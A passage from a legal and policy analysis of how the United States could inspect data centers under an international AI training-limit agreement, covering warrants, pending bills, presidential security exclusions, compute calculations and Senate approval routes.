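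The national limit of 20 visits a year would add to the problem, because it would reach only one in 20 American sites if the register held 400. Congress could require more visits without weakening its legal position, because regular inspection counted in the government's favor in *Dewey*, the mine safety case. The law could require at least four visits a year to each large site, on random dates, to deter cheating, and allow no more than eight, to protect Pellam from harassment.

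Advance notice could also give Pellam time to remove evidence before the warrant is issued. Nobody can move 20,000 chips unnoticed in a day, but an engineer can delete a log in seconds. The law would therefore have to require companies to keep their logs and to store them in a form that reveals later changes.

### Where to analyze logs and model weights

The chemical law bans sending physical samples to foreign laboratories, and a copy of a log might not count as a sample. For a data center, Congress would have to extend the ban to copies, network transfers and remote access from abroad. This protection matters most for the model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model, and Pellam cannot recover the copy.

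Inspectors could do most of the analysis at Dunmore. To check the approved run, they could pick a random 1 percent portion, have the computers repeat it, and compare the result with the weights Pellam saved during the original run, allowing for small numerical differences. Repeating the portion would take 5 × 10²¹ operations, or about 27 hours on 128 H100s at the same assumed speed, well within a 96-hour visit. The inspectors would take home only the result of the comparison.

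Two rules from the chemical law fit this procedure well. Officials may require a plant to provide a sample, and the plant's owner or the person in charge decides who takes it. Officials could likewise require Pellam to repeat the portion of the run while its engineers handled the code and the inspectors watched. Congress would have to write this duty into the statute, because a warrant to search a room does not clearly oblige a company to run a computation.

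A match would confirm the declared run, but inspectors would still need complete logs to show that Pellam had carried out no others. They would also have to trust the computers that repeat the work, and a foreign government might suspect that Pellam or American officials had tampered with those machines. The treaty body could bring its own sealed computers and leave their storage behind for destruction. An American laboratory certified by the treaty body could handle disputed cases.

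If China adopted the same ban, American experts could examine Chinese logs only inside China. That may be an acceptable exchange, since both governments want to protect their companies' models. But negotiators should write the treaty to allow these bans, so that they don't violate it as critics said the chemical ban violated the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### A suspected undeclared cluster

Suppose another treaty member accuses an invented company, Harrow Storage, of hiding 2,000 H100s in a warehouse near Tulsa. At the same assumed speed, these chips could complete a forbidden run in about two weeks. Harrow is not on the register and refuses entry. As at a chemical plant, officials would need a criminal warrant, based on evidence that someone had violated the American statute.

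Under current law, officials could prove the whole accusation and still not get that warrant. A company may own 2,000 AI chips without telling the government, so proving that the chips exist would not prove a crime. Joining a treaty would not by itself change this, because the treaty's limits would bind the United States and not Harrow. Congress would first have to make breaking those limits a crime.

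Congress could cover most cases with two offenses: willfully failing to register more than 16 H100s, and knowingly carrying out a training run above the treaty's limit. The registration offense would be more useful for getting into the building, because chip sales and shipments leave invoices, customs forms and delivery records, while a training run may leave evidence only on the computers. The 16-chip limit is also strict enough to be meaningful, since sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

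The strength of the application would depend on what the accuser and American investigators could show:

- A statement that intelligence reports point to the warehouse would not be enough, because the judge could not assess the source.
- High electricity use and waste heat would help but would probably not be enough alone, since a company may have lawful reasons for heavy computing.
- Invoices for 2,000 H100s, delivery records for the warehouse and the absence of any registration would probably give probable cause for the registration offense.
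- A former employee's dated, first-hand account of a large training run, supported by some of those records, could justify a search for evidence of the run as well.

If the only evidence is the invoices and delivery records, the warrant should let inspectors count the chips and copy records of who owns them, but not read every file on the servers. If they then saw clear signs of a forbidden run, American officials could seal the machines and ask for a second warrant. This would be slower than the search the accusing government would want, but it would give the judge a specific offense and place to consider.

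### Inspection powers in current bills

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the bill that comes closest to creating the necessary offenses. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that it would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases and that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

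The threshold for the pause is ten times the training limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. If Congress passed the bill and the United States joined such a treaty, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations would violate the treaty but not the pause. Officials could not base a criminal warrant on the treaty violation alone, so the two limits would have to match.

Another part of the bill might fill the gap. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so officials would not always need evidence that a company broke the law on purpose.

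Reason objects that this would outlaw models already in use, and the sponsors' statements that today's models can automate research support the objection. Such a broad offense could make probable cause easy to show at Pellam, where officials know which models the company runs. It would help less at Harrow's warehouse, where officials would need evidence of what was running, because the offense concerns AI systems and not chips. A registration duty would still be the simpler basis for a search.

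*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describes federal monitoring of frontier systems at every stage but does not mention inspections or warrants. If Pellam objected, an official would need a warrant or an established exception to the warrant requirement to enter its hall and monitor a system, whatever the agency's general powers.

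The Data Center Moratorium Act would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed further laws on safety, jobs and the environment. To enforce this, the bill would expressly allow the Secretary of Energy to conduct inspections, as well as issue subpoenas, require written answers and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill contains no warrant procedure, but under *Barlow's* the Secretary's inspectors would normally need a warrant if an owner refused them entry.

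The Secretary's inspections would also be unsuited to an AI treaty, because they would verify the construction ban and reports on matters such as energy, water, noise and wages, but not what the chips compute. The bill's definition of a data center might also exclude Harrow's warehouse. One test requires a capacity above 20 megawatts, combined with high-powered racks or liquid cooling. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the warehouse would use only 3 megawatts. The bill would then cover it only if the site develops or operates AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define.

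Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers to join an Energy Department testing program and disclose material such as code, training data and model weights, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would therefore have to hand over research data, which the chemical law protects. A developer that broke the rules could face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to the bill's text on congress.wiki.

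The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his co-authors work, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) and explained that it requires disclosure before deployment. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody. If Pellam trained a model and used it only internally, the disclosure duty might never apply. A treaty that limits training would need reports before a training run starts. The bill also sends the disclosures to a US department, and Congress might be much less willing to share them with foreign inspectors.

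A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful model. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, reported that the bill covers models costing at least $100 million to train and allows fines of up to $20 million a day. Officials who wanted to enter a data center to check that the company had obeyed would face the same warrant rules, though the order itself is not a search.

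*The Frontier Act*, a House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would provide for federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". Congress should base an inspection law on the same power over commerce, so that the law does not depend entirely on the power to carry out treaties, which three justices questioned in *Bond*.

### Licensing frontier computing

If Congress licensed frontier computing and regulated it in detail, the government could argue that data centers like Dunmore belong to a closely regulated industry and that inspectors need no warrant. The charter in the Sanders and Casar bill could serve as the license. A 2024 model bill, which TheZvi reviewed in *RTFB*, already proposed combining permits for AI systems with hardware monitoring by a new federal agency.

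The industry's danger would be the easier part to argue. The Data Center Moratorium Act, for example, quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. Findings like this would distinguish frontier training from the hotels in *Patel*. But most data centers also store ordinary business records or run websites, so the law would have to cover only large clusters of AI chips, with rules on their registration, security and use.

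The government would find it harder to show that requiring warrants would defeat the inspections. Officials can get a warrant without telling Pellam, so the inspection would still be a surprise. A judge can also rule in much less than the 35 hours a forbidden run would take. The government's argument is stronger for frequent, brief checks, such as reading a sealed power meter every week, because 52 identical applications a year would give Pellam little extra protection. A court would probably still expect a judge to approve a search of code.

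A license could also help because *See* did not rule out inspections before licensing. The department could refuse Pellam a charter until inspectors had counted the chips and installed meters. This would allow the first visit without a warrant, but it would not justify every later one, and it would not cover Harrow, which never applied for a license. Even if Congress chose licensing, it should keep a warrant procedure for cases in which a court rejected the exception.

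### Consent in permits and contracts

The government could instead make Pellam agree to inspections in advance. The Moratorium Act's rule on future permits is similar, since a company that refused an inspection might not get its next permit. A federal agency that buys Pellam's models could put a similar clause in the contract. These conditions are easier to defend than one attached to an unrelated benefit, because the inspection is clearly related to a permit to operate AI chips or a contract for AI services.

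Congress could not use this method if it copied the whole chemical law, because section 6712 bans such conditions. It would have to leave that section out or write an exception for AI.

Advance consent would also fail to bind some important parties. Dunmore, as the owner, would probably hold the building permit, but its consent would not waive Pellam's rights, so the law would have to require every tenant to sign before using the chips. An existing data center that needed no new permit could ignore the condition, a developer with no federal contract would lose nothing by refusing, and Harrow would not sign anything. Advance consent would therefore work best for new, registered sites with government customers. Even there, the agreement should state how often inspectors may come and what they may read.

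### Moving chips into government sites

The federal government may open its own buildings to foreign inspectors, so a third approach would place large clusters under government control. Scher and colleagues want to gather AI chips into monitored facilities. If the government owned the data hall and the chips, it could admit inspectors, let them count the machines and install cameras without asking Dunmore or Pellam.

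Taking the 20,000 H100s at Dunmore would cost $625 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues used, about $31,250 per chip. The government would have to pay a fair price as of the time it took them, and could face further claims over the building and Pellam's lease. It could reduce the cost by renting the chips or letting private owners keep title, but each right the owners kept would give them more grounds to object to inspections.

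Even if the government owned the chips, Pellam could still claim privacy in the code, weights and customer data on them. The government could require every user to accept monitoring before using its computers. That condition would be stronger than a clause in an ordinary permit because the government would be setting rules for its own equipment. But if Congress had forced Pellam to move to those computers, Pellam could argue that its agreement was not voluntary.

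This approach offers the firmest legal basis for permanent cameras and power meters. But it would concentrate valuable models in places that would attract spies and thieves. Someone would also still have to find chips like Harrow's before the government could move them.

### American officials search while foreigners observe

Under the fourth approach, American officials would search Pellam's hall while foreign inspectors watched, as Yoo proposed for chemical plants. This would answer his Appointments Clause objection, but the Americans would still need Pellam's consent, a warrant, or an exception to the warrant requirement.

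The arrangement is more useful for protecting secrets. An American engineer could open Pellam's code, repeat the chosen portion of the training run, and show the foreign team whether the results matched. The foreign inspectors would have to trust that the engineer had used the right files. Pellam could reduce this reliance on trust by giving the treaty body a digital fingerprint of each file when it submitted its declaration. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal its contents. The inspectors could then confirm that a file was the one Pellam had declared, though not that Pellam had declared every file.

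As with chemical plants, other governments could demand the same arrangement, and a government that was cheating could steer American observers away from the evidence. The treaty could limit this risk by letting the foreign observers choose which racks the officials open and which runs they repeat, within rules an American judge had approved.

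## Presidential refusal and Senate consent for an AI agreement

Warrants protect companies such as Dunmore and Pellam, but some data centers also hold government secrets. If Congress copied the whole chemical law for AI, that would include section 6727, which lets the President keep inspectors out of any American facility if the visit may threaten national security. A President might use that power at a chemical plant to protect a secret aircraft coating. In a data center, secret government work and forbidden work could run on the same chips, so keeping inspectors away from the first could also keep them from finding the second.

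### Why governments would want an exception

Suppose Pellam also runs its models for an intelligence agency, on 4,000 of the 20,000 chips in Dunmore's hall. Foreign inspectors could learn from the chip logs how heavily the agency uses AI and when its use rises, perhaps just before an operation. If Pellam has trained a model on classified reports, someone who copied the model's weights might be able to extract parts of those reports. An inspector could also hide a listening device in a rack. American officials can cover a secret machine at a chemical plant, but they would find it harder to screen off one customer's work on shared computers.

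A President would therefore want some way to refuse an inspection. China and any other government whose armed forces use AI would want one for the same reasons. The standard in section 6727 is so low that a government could meet it for almost any large cluster of AI chips. Since other countries have already borrowed American arguments for limiting chemical inspections, American negotiators should ask only for exceptions they would accept from a rival.

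The security exclusion in the nuclear Additional Protocol is a poor precedent for an AI agreement. Nobody expected inspections under the Protocol to prove that the United States had no nuclear weapons, but under an AI agreement each government would promise that no forbidden training was taking place anywhere in its territory, including in military buildings.

A dispute over a refusal would also be hard to settle. Scher and colleagues propose an Executive Council that starts with only two members, the United States and China. If each had one vote, neither could outvote the other. The government whose inspectors were turned away could do little except refuse inspections in return or leave the agreement.

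### What one exempt data center could compute

An illustration shows how much computing a single refusal could hide. The figures are assumptions and do not describe a real site. Suppose the President exempts a data center with one million chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The chips achieve 40 percent of that speed on average, and they run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

1,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations

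That is about 3,500 times the limit of 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues proposed for a training run. The exempt site would reach 10²² operations, the point at which a run needs approval, in 25 seconds and the limit in 42 minutes.

A looser limit would not solve the problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described 10²⁶ operations as the usual threshold at the time for extra government scrutiny. The exempt site would pass that threshold in less than three days.

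The calculation assumes that all the chips could work together on one training run, which would require very fast connections between them. But a government that wanted to break the 10²⁴ limit would need only a small part of the site, because a run of that size would use less than 0.01 percent of what the chips could do in a year.

Nobody could keep the existence of such a site secret. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the figure used earlier for the Tulsa warehouse, it would need 1.5 gigawatts, and its power lines and cooling equipment would be visible from space. Other governments would know that the United States had an enormous exempt data center but could not find out what it was doing. They might respond by exempting sites of their own, even if the President had refused for an honest reason.

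### Narrower exceptions

Negotiators could limit inspectors to agreed areas. At Magna, Soviet inspectors watched the gates and never entered the plant, which worked because a missile is too large to remove unnoticed. A trained model can be sent out over a cable or used inside the building, so inspectors outside the data hall would need some information about the chips.

Belfield describes a check in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which would protect an intelligence agency's secrets well. The check would be most useful for chips that are supposed to be idle, because a busy chip could be training a forbidden model or answering an analyst's question. Scher and colleagues want chips to carry tamper-resistant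 devices that could tell training from the use of existing models, but governments would first have to develop these devices.

Another design would let the President refuse entry but require him to offer other proof by a deadline. Electricity readings would not be enough, since a forbidden run could use only a tiny share of the site's capacity. Limits on the connections between chips are more promising. Scher and Thiergart suggested isolating chips in groups of 128. At the speed in the illustration, one such group would need more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ operations.

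Inspectors could check and seal the wiring before any classified work moved in. The agency could keep using existing models but not train large new ones. Some officials would object to that, but no longer on grounds of secrecy. A government that wants to train a military model above the limit is asking for an exemption from the agreement's main rule, and it should have to negotiate for one openly.

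If the parties did want such an exemption, they could cap the number of exempt chips. The table uses the same speed per chip as the illustration.

| Exempt chips | Operations in 100 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.8 × 10²³ | About a year |
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 7 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 42 minutes |

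Enforcing the training limit would require a cap of about 80 exempt chips, which is probably too few for any major military power. A cap of 10,000 would allow training runs well above the limit but would stop either side from secretly training at thousands of times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and by that reasoning 10,000 exempt chips are too many. But governments that mainly fear a rival's sudden lead might accept that number.

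The best compromise is probably to list a few exempt halls in the agreement, cap the number of chips in them, and seal the wiring so that the chips stay in small groups. The President could then turn inspectors away from those halls without breaking a promise, whereas using section 6727 to keep them out of a chemical plant would break one. Foreign inspectors could check the cap largely from outside the halls if the parties tracked new chips from the factory, since few companies make them. Older chips would be harder to count.

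### Treaty, statute or political commitment

An AI agreement would not have to be a treaty in the constitutional sense. Congress could instead approve it by ordinary law, making it a congressional-executive agreement. Or the President could make a political commitment, a promise to other governments that has no legal force.

| Route | Approval needed | Legally binding between governments? | Can officials make an owner admit inspectors? |
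|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Yes | Only if Congress also passes a statute |
| Statute | A majority in each house, usually 60 senators to end debate, and the President's signature | Yes | Yes, if the statute sets up warrants and penalties |
| Political commitment | The President's decision | No | No |

In practice, the treaty route requires two successful Senate votes, one on the treaty and one on a law covering warrants, registration and penalties. A single statute could approve the agreement and cover all of these, which would avoid a gap like the one between ratification of the Convention and the Implementation Act.

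The U.S. Department of Justice's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) makes the legal case for using a statute. Congress was considering a ban on any agreement that substantially changed the 1972 treaty on missile defenses unless the Senate approved the agreement as a treaty. The department advised that Congress could authorize such changes by statute, even to an arms control treaty. It reasoned that Congress can add its own powers to the President's broad powers over foreign affairs, as it has since the 1790s with agreements on debts and mail. As a direct precedent, it cited the SALT I agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, which President Nixon submitted to both houses in 1972 and Congress approved by joint resolution.

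The department acknowledged, however, that the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe regarded the Treaty Clause as the exclusive route. It also quoted a 1988 State Department memo stating that all but one of the significant arms control agreements of recent decades had gone to the Senate as treaties. The opinion is advice within the executive branch, and courts need not follow it. Still, the SALT I precedent makes the statute route legally defensible, even if many senators would see it as an attempt to bypass them.

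Presidents have also used political commitments for arms control. According to the same opinion, the United States and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961 under an unwritten agreement that the Senate never approved. Each government could keep that promise by stopping its own tests. But to keep a promise to admit inspectors to Pellam's hall, the President would need Pellam's consent or a law that lets officials seek a warrant.

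### Whether AI chips are armaments

Two rules limit how the President can make arms agreements. The first, 22 U.S.C. 2573(b), dates from 1961 and appears in the U.S. Code section titled *Policy formulation*. It bars any action based on an act of Congress from committing the country to cut or cap its forces or weapons "in a militarily significant manner", unless the President uses the treaty power or Congress passes a further law.

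The Senate took a stricter position in Condition 25 of its 1997 consent to the Convention, declaring that it would consider agreements of this kind "only pursuant to the treaty power". The resolution called all its conditions binding on the President, but Condition 25 describes how the Senate intended to act. A later Senate can depart from that position, and a law passed by both houses would be valid despite the declaration. The declaration has practical force because of the filibuster, which would let 41 senators who insisted on a treaty block a statute.

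Neither text mentions computing. Both refer to the armaments "of the United States", which most naturally means weapons that belong to the government. Pellam's chips belong to a company and are used mostly to answer customers' questions. An agreement that covered only commercial data centers would therefore probably fall outside both rules. An opponent could argue, however, that the armed forces will depend on commercial models, so a limit on training would also limit the armed forces.

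That argument is much stronger if the agreement covers the Pentagon's own clusters. An AI system that selects targets looks like part of a weapon, and a ban on training a better one could be militarily significant. No known court decision has applied either rule to AI.

The refusal power thus affects the route to consent. If negotiators exempt military computing, they can argue more convincingly that the agreement does not limit American armaments, and Condition 25 gives senators less reason to demand a treaty. But the exemption also makes the agreement less valuable to other governments. A treaty is the safest course if the agreement covers military computing, though a statute would also satisfy section 2573(b). A political commitment might fall outside the section because it does not legally "obligate" the United States.

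### The new Senate

The Senate arithmetic looks better for an agreement than it did for the Convention in 1997. According to Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, the November 2026 elections gave the Democratic caucus 56 seats and Republicans 44. If all 56 supported a treaty, they would need 11 Republicans to reach 67 votes, whereas supporters of the Convention needed 22 and got 29. A statute would need only four Republicans to end debate in the Senate, and Democrats were expected to hold the House by about 259 seats to 176.

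It is far from certain that all 56 would vote yes. Senator Sanders, an independent in the caucus, wants strict limits on AI and sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But several new Democrats come from states that usually vote Republican, and a senator who favors regulating American companies might still refuse to let Chinese inspectors into their buildings.

Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson that a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because few senators are centrists. If the same held for a treaty, the gap between 60 and 67 votes might matter less than it seems. Casey Burgat of George Washington University, however, saw little room for bipartisan lawmaking.

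The President is a bigger obstacle than the vote count. In 1997 a President who wanted the treaty bargained with a Senate committee chairman who opposed it. The Senate that convenes in January 2027 may be more open to limits on AI, but President Trump has so far chosen voluntary standards. The Senate cannot consent to a treaty until a President has negotiated and submitted it. Congress could pass a law over Trump's veto with 67 senators and 290 representatives, but it could not make him reach an agreement with China.

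### Voluntary auditors and the Manchester Compact

Trump set out his approach in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI companies had signed the voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) added that the audits would be independent, and that Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety and supported the rapid expansion of data centers. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

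The accord avoids the Fourth Amendment problem because an auditor whom a company invites in needs no warrant. But other governments have no say in choosing the auditors and no right to the results, and a rival would have good reason to doubt a report that an American company had commissioned. The audits could still help prepare for an agreement if companies got used to keeping complete chip logs and showing them to outsiders.

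Britain wants something more international. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- people can control AI systems and step in when they go wrong
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly
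- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The statement does not propose a limit on training or a right for foreign inspectors to enter data centers. As outlined, the compact looks like a political commitment, and Trump could join it without asking the Senate. It could help create common standards. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish these for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) cautions that Britain needs the United States and China to take part.

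Belfield sketched a path from this kind of cooperation to inspections. Governments would first test AI models together, then agree on safeguards, monitor compliance and finally try out inspections of data centers. Countries that refused to take part could not import advanced chips. That would give importing countries a strong reason to join, but it would put much less pressure on the United States, whose own export controls are the basis of the plan. American chemical companies stood to lose exports in 1997 if the Senate rejected the Convention, but AI companies face no such penalty today.

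None of the six companies that signed the accord appears to have taken a public position on foreign inspectors in its data centers. Their support for voluntary audits does not show they would accept foreign inspectors, because a company can choose its auditor and end the contract. The chemical industry, by contrast, had publicly backed the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections before the Senate's 1997 vote.

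Supporters of an agreement can point to what AI executives have said about the danger. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. An executive with such views might welcome a limit that bound every rival, but might also fear that inspectors would pass the company's methods to those rivals. No company has said publicly which concern would outweigh the other.

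### Arguments senators would hear

Supporters would first cite the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put it at around 10 percent, far more than governments accept from nuclear power. They estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. An agreement with inspections would slow both countries and let Americans examine Chinese data centers, which they cannot do now. Senator Lugar made a similar argument for the Convention. Supporters would add that waiting makes verification harder, because chips spread and new methods may need fewer of them.

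Opponents could reply that the United States would give up its lead in the most important technology of the age for a promise it might be unable to check. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would end that lead, risk leaking secrets and hurt industry. A limit on chips would not be enough, because algorithms improve each year and make models more capable with the same amount of computing. Governments would also have to restrict research, which many Americans would find harder to accept than inspections. American owners could go to independent courts to insist on warrants, while owners in China would have much less protection against the state, and the Chinese government could decide what inspectors saw.

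The agreement's scope would affect how many people opposed it. Belfield thought governments could concentrate on five to ten of the largest companies. The draft by Scher and colleagues would cover anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, including universities and small firms. Under that draft, opponents could repeat Senator Hutchison's 1997 argument that foreign inspectors would visit ordinary businesses.

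A broad refusal power might reassure some of these senators, but it would also strengthen their best argument. If the President can close any American data center to inspectors, China will demand the same right, and opponents can then say that nobody can verify Chinese compliance. Opponents of the Convention made a similar argument in 1996, citing limits on inspections that the United States itself had requested.

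Even if the Senate consented, it would probably attach conditions. It could repeat the 1997 warrant rule and extend the ban on sending samples abroad to cover copies of model weights. It could also borrow Condition 21, which let a Defense Department agency help owners prepare for inspections, with the owners' consent. Senators worried about China would surely also want regular reports on whether other members were complying, as Condition 10 called for.

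Condition 6, which requires the President to submit every amendment of the Convention to the Senate as a treaty, would fit an AI agreement badly. Scher and colleagues expect governments to adjust the training limits after the agreement takes effect, and a two-thirds vote on each change could leave the limits years behind the technology. Condition 23 sets a faster procedure for adding chemicals to the Convention's lists. The President must notify the Foreign Relations Committee within 10 days of learning of a proposed addition, report on its likely effects within 60 days, and consult the Senate on whether to object. The Senate could use the same procedure for small changes to a training limit and keep the two-thirds vote for new inspection powers.
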